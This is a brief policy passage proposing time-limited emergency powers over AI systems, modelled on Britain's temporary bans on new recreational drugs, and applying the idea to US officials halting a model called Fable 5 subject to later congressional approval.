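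Legislators can agree in advance on emergency powers for dangers that can't wait 30 days or that the limit may not cover. Britain did this for new recreational drugs because chemists were inventing legal substitutes faster than Parliament could ban them. A minister can now ban a new drug at once for up to a year while experts study it, but the ban lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. A similar power over AI would have let American officials stop Fable 5 without using export controls designed for another purpose. The officials would have had to give their reasons, and a lasting halt would have required a vote in Congress.
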